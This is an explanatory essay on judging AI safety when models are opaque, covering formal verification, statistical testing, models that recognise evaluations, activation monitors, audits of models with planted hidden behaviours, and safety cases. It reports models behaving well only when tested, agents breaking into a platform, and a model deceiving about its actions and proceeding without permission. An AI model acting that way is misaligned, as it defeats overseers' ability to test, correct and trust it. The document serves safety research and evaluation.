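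Two sentence classifiers in the competition show what can go wrong when researchers turn a property of language into mathematics. One deals with people asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, and the other with medical questions. The researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of numbers, and treated each list as a point in 30 dimensions. They then drew the smallest box containing all the points for a sentence. The property to be proved is that the classifier gives the right class for every point in the box.

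A proof of this covers every point in the box, including versions of the sentence that the researchers never generated. But other versions may fall outside the box, so the proof doesn't establish that the classifier handles every rewording. A counterexample may also be a point in the box that no real sentence would produce.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Many safety properties concern the effects of a system's outputs on the world, so a proof about the network alone is not enough. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of approaches with three components:

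- A *world model* describes how the system's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them.
- A *safety specification* states the property that the system should have.
- A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

For example, an opaque AI system might control the outflow from a reservoir that overflows above 100 units. According to the world model, rain adds at most 5 units an hour, and the gate can release up to 6. Every hour the AI system proposes an outflow, and the verifier rejects the proposal if the level could go above 100. At a level of 97, it rejects any outflow below 2, because 97 + 5 − 2 = 100. Since the gate can release water faster than the rain adds it, there is always a safe choice. As long as the world model is right, the reservoir can never overflow, however the AI system works.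 If a storm adds 8 units in an hour, the level could reach 103 even though the proof has no mistake.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model should cover all the effects that matter to the specification, but does not have to describe everything. Where feasible, it should also overestimate the range of what can happen. But too high an estimate can make a guarantee impossible. If the model allowed for 8 units of rain every hour, water could keep arriving faster than this gate could let it out.

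One objection is that accurate predictions from a world model are not enough to establish safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, reaches this conclusion because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or the carrying out of an action. At the reservoir, a gauge that reads 90 when the level is 97 would invalidate the guarantee even if the rain forecast were perfect.

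A harder problem is that some systems act on surroundings that nobody can model well. Engineers know a lot about water and gates, but the world model for a chatbot that advises millions of people would have to include how those people respond to advice. Developers could train a neural network to predict this, but that network might be as opaque as the chatbot. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents should learn world models that a computer can analyse formally, with a measurable error. It cites early results for several parts but presents the whole plan as a vision. For now, the approach seems much more promising for machinery with well-known physics than for a general assistant.

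### Whether short proofs need understanding

Proofs that cover every possible input can be extremely long, even for a simple network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and devised 102 proof strategies, each of which uses a network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

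All these networks work in much the same way. A network gives each number in the list a weight, which becomes about 3.4 times as large when the number goes up by one, and then copies the number with the most weight. The table shows the average accuracy the researchers could prove across the networks with different amounts of computation.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
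|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into separate parts | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use what each part does | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement based on how the parts behave | 2 million | 34.9% |

Running the network on all 16.8 million lists requires no understanding. The next strategy relies on the network adding up separate contributions from the numbers in a list. If the network is right on certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also be right on lists that combine them. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million. The shorter proofs also use the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. They have to allow for the other influences on the weight, so they prove less.

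The shorter proofs generally left fewer aspects of the network unexplained. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. A proof that was both short and strong therefore needed more mechanistic understanding. Gross and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from single-layer networks that perform a very simple task.

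They also ran into the problem that a proof has to allow for the worst way small errors could combine, which is why ARC prefers heuristic explanations. If 100 errors of 0.01 all point in the same direction, they add up to 1, but if their directions are random, the total is typically about 0.1. Errors also multiply as they pass through a network, and one worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

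Wu and colleagues later used the same method on networks that combine shuffles. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which also lists a follow-up by Jaburi and colleagues, treats the method as a general way to test explanations, because an inaccurate or needlessly complicated explanation will not lead to a short proof of a strong guarantee.

Short proofs may not always require understanding. The proof about Pythagorean triples is vastly shorter than a list of all the colourings, yet nobody understands it, and a computer might find similar proofs about networks. But the programs in the competition succeed mainly on small regions or small networks. If broad guarantees for large networks depend on good explanations, the obstacles to interpretability will also limit formal verification.

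### Who verifies the verifier

Anyone who relies on a computer to check a proof has to trust the computer and its software. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), Yampolskiy argues that this leads to an infinite regress, because each verifier needs another to check it. People can therefore become more confident in a proof but never completely certain. He adds that the chain typically ends with one person, whose own reasoning nobody can verify.

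Verification programs make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample they claimed to have found. The winner had one such failure, on a set of questions that included deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded failures, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

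A program called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the small vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123. This may be a real advance, but ACT had ten failures on other questions. The transformer questions are also a poor test for false proofs, because the people who set them had removed most of the questions with counterexamples.

The usual way to stop the regress is to separate finding a proof from checking it. The software that found the proof about Pythagorean triples is complicated, but nobody has to trust it, because it wrote down every step in a standard format. A much simpler program can check the steps and reject any that break the rules. People can read the checker if it is small enough, and several teams can write their own. It then doesn't matter whether the proof came from a mathematician, a buggy program or an untrusted AI system.

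The competition's organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they do not yet require a checkable proof when a program reports that no counterexample exists. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal.

Yampolskiy is right that a small checker does not provide complete certainty. Hardware can fail, and someone may have translated the original question into the wrong formula. But the remaining doubt can be very small. If three checkers each had a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a false proof, and their mistakes were independent, all three would accept it only one time in a billion. Real checkers probably share some mistakes, so the true chance would be higher.

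Gumbau Mezquita argues that using AI systems to supervise other AI systems leads to a regress that cannot end. On this view, a supervisor weaker than the system it audits has blind spots that the system can exploit, while the safety of an equally general supervisor is just as undecidable as that of the system it audits. This is a serious problem for a supervisor that has to judge whether any given system is safe. The argument applies much less to a proof checker, which only has to decide whether each step of a given proof follows the rules. Even a more capable system cannot get a false proof past a checker whose rules are sound and whose software has no bugs. But the checker will reject every safe system for which nobody can find a proof of safety.

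### Limits around an opaque system

A filter that blocks one exact string is not the only guarantee that developers can build around an opaque network. For example, a network might recommend y units of a drug to a pump, which then gives

dose = min(10, max(0, y))

The dose is between 0 and 10 units whatever y is. The proof takes one line and applies to every possible network, including one that somebody has retrained or tampered with. If the pump also keeps a running total, its designers can prove that no patient receives more than 40 units in a day. These proofs assume that the network cannot affect the dose in any other way, such as by changing the pump's software.

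Limits like these work best for quantities that are easy to measure, such as a dose. For the meaning of a text, the sentence classifiers' designers suggest using small verified networks to filter text before it reaches a larger model. Such a filter is small enough for today's best programs to settle every question about it in the competition. However, the language model that turns sentences into numbers is still unverified. If it places a dangerous request outside the boxes that the proofs cover, the filter may let the request through.

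A fixed limit also must allow every output that is sometimes right. If some patients need 10 units, the limit must allow 10 units, even though the pump could then give that dose to a patient who needs none.

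## Judging safety from tests and audits when the inside stays opaque

A limit on the pump guarantees that no patient receives more than 10 units at once, but it does not show that each patient receives the right dose. Nobody can define "the right dose" exactly enough to prove that every patient receives it, so a verifier has to test the system on some cases and infer how it will behave on the rest.

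### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use. A tester draws n inputs independently from the same source, and the system passes every test. The chance of this result is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

which is 5 per cent when pn is about 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, a clean record would therefore have less than a 5 per cent chance. Statisticians call 3/n the upper limit on the failure rate with 95 per cent confidence, and they call this shortcut the rule of three.

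| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These figures are upper limits. A system that passes a million tests without a failure may never fail, but the tests alone cannot rule out 3,000 failures a day. Raising the confidence level to 99 per cent only increases the limit to 4.6/n, but halving the limit at the same confidence level takes twice as many tests.

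### When the tests differ from real use

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If a tester makes a million prompts by rewording 1,000 originals, the million may provide little more evidence than the 1,000 would. The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If she notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n, and for harms such as subtly bad advice she may notice far fewer than half.

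The assumption that the tests come from the same source as real inputs is harder to meet. If no kind of input is more than r times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most r times the failure rate in the tests. With r = 10, a million tests without a failure still allow up to 30,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. If some kind of input occurs in use but never in the tests, r has no upper limit and the rule gives no guarantee. The staircase inspector was in this position when she tested only with the maintenance signal off.

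Users can also change the inputs on purpose. Amodei points out that there are a huge number of possible ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and that people can discover one only by trying. Once someone publishes a trick, inputs that no tester tried can become common within a day.

### When a model recognises a test

Even tests with perfectly realistic inputs can mislead if the model detects that they are tests. *Interpretability*, Olah's 2021 call for research, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of this problem. A capable system with bad goals would have the same reason to behave well under observation as one with good goals, because behaving well gets it released.

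Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction a of them. Only the other n × (1 − a) tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the limit becomes

3 / (n × (1 − a))

If the model recognises 26 per cent of a million tests, the limit rises only from 3 to about 4 in a million. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of them, only 1,000 informative tests remain, and the limit is 3 in 1,000. A very cautious model might not need to recognise tests. If it behaved well until it had strong evidence that it was in real use, no ordinary test would reveal anything.

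Current models recognise some tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic researchers looked for signs of test recognition in a model's activations. They found them in about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and in 16 per cent of a test of destructive coding. The figure was under 1 per cent in real conversations that users had agreed to share, so the method was not simply flagging everything.

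A model may also write in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that developers usually measure this by having another model read the reasoning, and include the results in their system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that such figures are only a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

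A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a verifier only if it changes what the model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence about acting on it as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of several open-weight models and found little effect on their answers. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests. Other researchers trained models on documents describing how safety tests are designed. The models then scored as safer without mentioning a test, so a verifier who relied on their written reasoning would have had no warning.

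Training can make a model more or less likely to remark that it is being tested. Bharadwaj and Kirk followed an open model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. It almost never made such remarks after learning to predict text, made them much more often after learning from example answers, and made them less often after training on people's preferences between answers. The remarks increased again with reinforcement learning, and Aranguri and Bloom found that prolonging that stage roughly doubled them.

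Testers can respond by making tests more realistic or by interfering with the model's ability to recognise them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes how Anthropic's researchers did the second with a Claude Sonnet model. They pushed the model's activations in a chosen direction, and this simple method worked better than complicated ones. The method helps only to the extent that the researchers have found the right direction. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes instead that auditors narrow their claims. If a model behaves differently when a test looks like a test, the auditor should certify only its behaviour under the conditions she tested, not its safety in general.

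### What partial interpretability adds

Tests are good at finding problems people anticipate. Olah hopes that interpretability will help auditors find the problems nobody thought to test for, much as programmers find faults by reading code. His example is CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Researchers examining its neurons found some that respond to mental health, pregnancy and religion, and one for Asian culture that made the phrase "I feel pressured" more likely. To test for that connection, someone would have had to think of it first.

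Auditors can make a discovery like this without explaining the rest of the model, and can then write an ordinary test for it. But superposition makes such discoveries less clear. Olah points out that if a "female" neuron excites "nurse" and inhibits "doctor", auditors will probably recognise a bias. If a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls, they may not know what the connection means.

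Developers also use activations to monitor models as they run. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded a system in which classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token it produces (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). When a classifier flags a possible problem, automated investigators examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Like the probe that detected the planted trigger for insecure code, these classifiers can work without anyone understanding the whole model, but someone has to decide in advance what they should detect.

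### Auditing models with planted faults

Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in a model and asking them to find it. Amodei describes such a game, which Anthropic ran in 2025. One team gave a model an alignment problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that auditors can find a hidden fault in a model that nobody fully understands. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and Amodei does not claim that they needed the tools to find it.

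*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark with 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers planted each behaviour by training the model either on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models, also in two ways, not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

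The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could hold conversations with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows the average success rate over 16 audits of each model.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
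| Also summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Also changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Also many answers whose opening words a second model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Also many messages that the model wrote in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Also many continuations of plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The three best tools use a second model to produce many varied prompts, and return the target's responses to the agent. None of them examines the target's internals. The same techniques were no better than conversation when used without the second model.

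Interpretability tools helped only with some models. On those trained on documents and given the weaker training in secrecy, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. They made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations, and sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any type of model. The agent was partly responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced the right evidence, the agent sometimes overlooked it, mistook it for noise or failed to draw the right conclusion from it, so a stronger auditor might get more from the same tools.

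The agent's success rate depended heavily on how a behaviour had been planted. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits of models trained on documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger secrecy training. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resembles one that acquires a hidden objective in ordinary training.

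### What a failed search shows

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and her method would find it 58 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 per cent

A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence against a hidden objective, but here it only halves the risk. To reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent, her method would have to find more than 99 per cent of hidden objectives.

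Repeating an audit with the same tool mostly finds the same behaviours again, because some are much harder to find than others. With conversation alone, the agent in *AuditBench* found an unusual concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. If each audit missed 42 per cent of objectives independently, six audits would together miss only about 0.5 per cent, but such differences in difficulty make the real figure higher. A different tool can help more than repetition, even if its average success rate is lower. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the tendency to defer in 41 audits, although it found the concern for animal welfare in only 37.

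The auditor's biggest problem is that she does not know her detection rate. The 58 per cent figure comes from planted behaviours, and nobody has measured the rate for a hidden objective that arose by itself in a more capable model. If her search finds something, she does not need the rate, because she can confirm the finding by testing the model for it.

### How reliable detection could become

In his 2025 essay, Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He reports that Anthropic aims for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. But he worries that such AI may arrive before interpretability reaches that point, perhaps in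 2026 or 2027.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but has abandoned it. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, he grants that a deceptive system can easily fake its outputs and that faking its internal workings seems much harder. But he thinks people who argue this way hold tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools also have errors. He expects neither approach to make people highly confident that a superintelligence is safe. He tentatively sets that bar at a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is not very sure of this forecast, partly because large numbers of capable AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

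Much of the discussion under Nanda's post is about how anyone could prove that a model contains no circuit for deception. One reader suggested that people who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part. Another replied that present explanations account for more like 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts they describe. Someone also worried that, even if people understood 99.9 per cent of a model, many parts that make sense individually might combine in unexpected ways.

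One commenter argued for looking inside models because tests that work well on laboratory models may do worse on commercial ones. Developers have trained commercial models hard to sound friendly, so the models' activations may be more reliable evidence than their words. This is a good reason to keep both kinds of evidence, and Nanda agrees that interpretability belongs in what he calls a portfolio of imperfect defences. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he considers simple and boring but effective.

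Imperfect defences are much stronger together only if they fail in different cases. If 5 per cent of dangerous models could recognise and evade every test, adding more tests would never bring the share missed below 5 per cent. Interpretability is most valuable alongside tests if it does not share their weaknesses.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues take a position closer to Nanda's than to Amodei's. They use "interpretability gap" to mean the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how models do it, and they warn that this gap may widen as models grow. Guarantees that rest on incomplete understanding may then fail unexpectedly. They also list false confidence, from partial or incorrect explanations, among the risks of interpretability research.

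These positions conflict less than they seem to. A method that detected most problems would satisfy Amodei's goal for 2027 and still fall far short of 99.9 per cent. The remaining disagreement is whether a few more years of research can close that gap, and no experiment has settled it.

### Safety cases

Someone still has to decide whether to use a system when the evidence is incomplete. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies support such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It can combine proofs, tests and audits, and it should state what each part of the argument assumes.

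For example, a developer might argue that a coding agent is very unlikely to leak customers' data. In a million internal tasks, nobody saw the agent try, so by the rule of three it tries in at most 3 tasks in a million. In separate tests, a monitor stopped 99 per cent of staged attempts. If both figures hold in real use, leaks should occur in at most about 3 tasks in 100 million. A critic would ask whether the same monitor was used to look for attempts in the million tasks, because the first figure would then depend on the second. They would also ask whether the agent could tell when the monitor was likely to fail, and make its attempts only then.

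It is easiest to argue that a system is safe when it cannot cause serious harm even if it tries. In 2024 Anthropic considered a harder situation, in which developers cannot rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe, deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities or undermine monitoring. A safety case for that model has to explain why it would not try to do these things or why it would fail. The first explanation is especially hard to support when the model is opaque.

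On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be difficult. Shifting the focus of safety cases from deployment to training makes sense because a model can do damage before its release. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

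The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the proposed safeguards:

- Developers track how often a model recognises tests, and set levels that block further progress.
- Automated graders do not see the model's chain of thought.
- Developers keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
- If a model takes a misaligned action, a live monitor alerts someone and can pause the run.

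The proposal also has rules for the people involved, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

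The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi considers them far better than current practice but not enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that an approach based on listing risks may miss one. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Counting attempts would improve the statistics, because attempts are more common than successes and so reveal a problem sooner.

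OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to public release. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

### Choices when verification falls short

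A developer who cannot verify that a system is safe can restrict its use. By the rule of three, a system that passes a million tests without a failure could still fail up to 3,000 times a day at a billion daily uses, but only about once in eleven months at 1,000 daily uses. The developer can also keep the system away from decisions where a mistake would be serious. Amodei notes that many financial and safety-critical businesses already avoid opaque models for this reason, and that the law requires an explanation for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments.

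Another choice is to build a system that people can read more easily, at whatever cost in computing power or ability that involves.

A developer can also accept the remaining risk, which is more reasonable when the potential harm is small. At the limit of 3 failures in a million, a failure that costs $1,000 adds an average of 0.3 cents to the cost of each use, which many services could afford. A failure that costs $1 trillion adds $3 million. So a million tests can be ample evidence for a system that recommends films but almost worthless for one that could cause a catastrophe.

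The last option is not to deploy the system or train it further. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. According to its head of safety systems, quoted by thezvi from the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking for permission. In August, the company had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. Tests were enough to stop GPT-6.1 Astra because one clear failure can show that a system is unsafe, but passing any number of tests would not have shown that it was safe in all conditions.

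### Who has to prove what

When tests and audits of an opaque system are inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Critics cannot point to a mechanism that would cause harm, so the system will usually go ahead if they must show that it is dangerous. It will usually wait if the developer must show that it is safe, because the developer cannot rule out such a mechanism.

Many people want developers to have to show that their systems are safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that a company should have to guarantee that its training will not interfere with other people's computers, even if that is hard to do. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve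 its safeguards, arguing in part that OpenAI admits it does not fully know how the service works.

David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who helped write the company's framework for dangerous capabilities, objects to releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports his view that AI companies should operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of protection that allow for human error. OpenAI replied that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to.

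The main argument against a strict burden of proof is that it may be impossible to meet. Nobody can prove that a general assistant will never do harm, so a rule that demanded such proof would ban every assistant, including those that do far more good than harm. Amodei also argues against requiring companies to run interpretability tests yet, because it is unclear what a law should require. He would make companies disclose their safety practices instead. In response to Heelan's demand, thezvi accepts some expected damage if the company can pay for it and does, but considers unlimited damage a very different case. This seems the most defensible rule because it requires stronger evidence as the possible harm grows, though people would still disagree about how much harm a given system could do.

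Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports OpenAI's view that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, "unless and until it can be done safely". A later OpenAI proposal, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), would have companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models. OpenAI wants these standards to apply to the whole industry so that a careful company does not fall behind. The proposal does not settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

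Someone also has to judge whether the burden of proof has been met. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, everyone who can veto a run works for OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how, in November, the company gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports. thezvi also points out that OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access, and that the evaluators have less than that.
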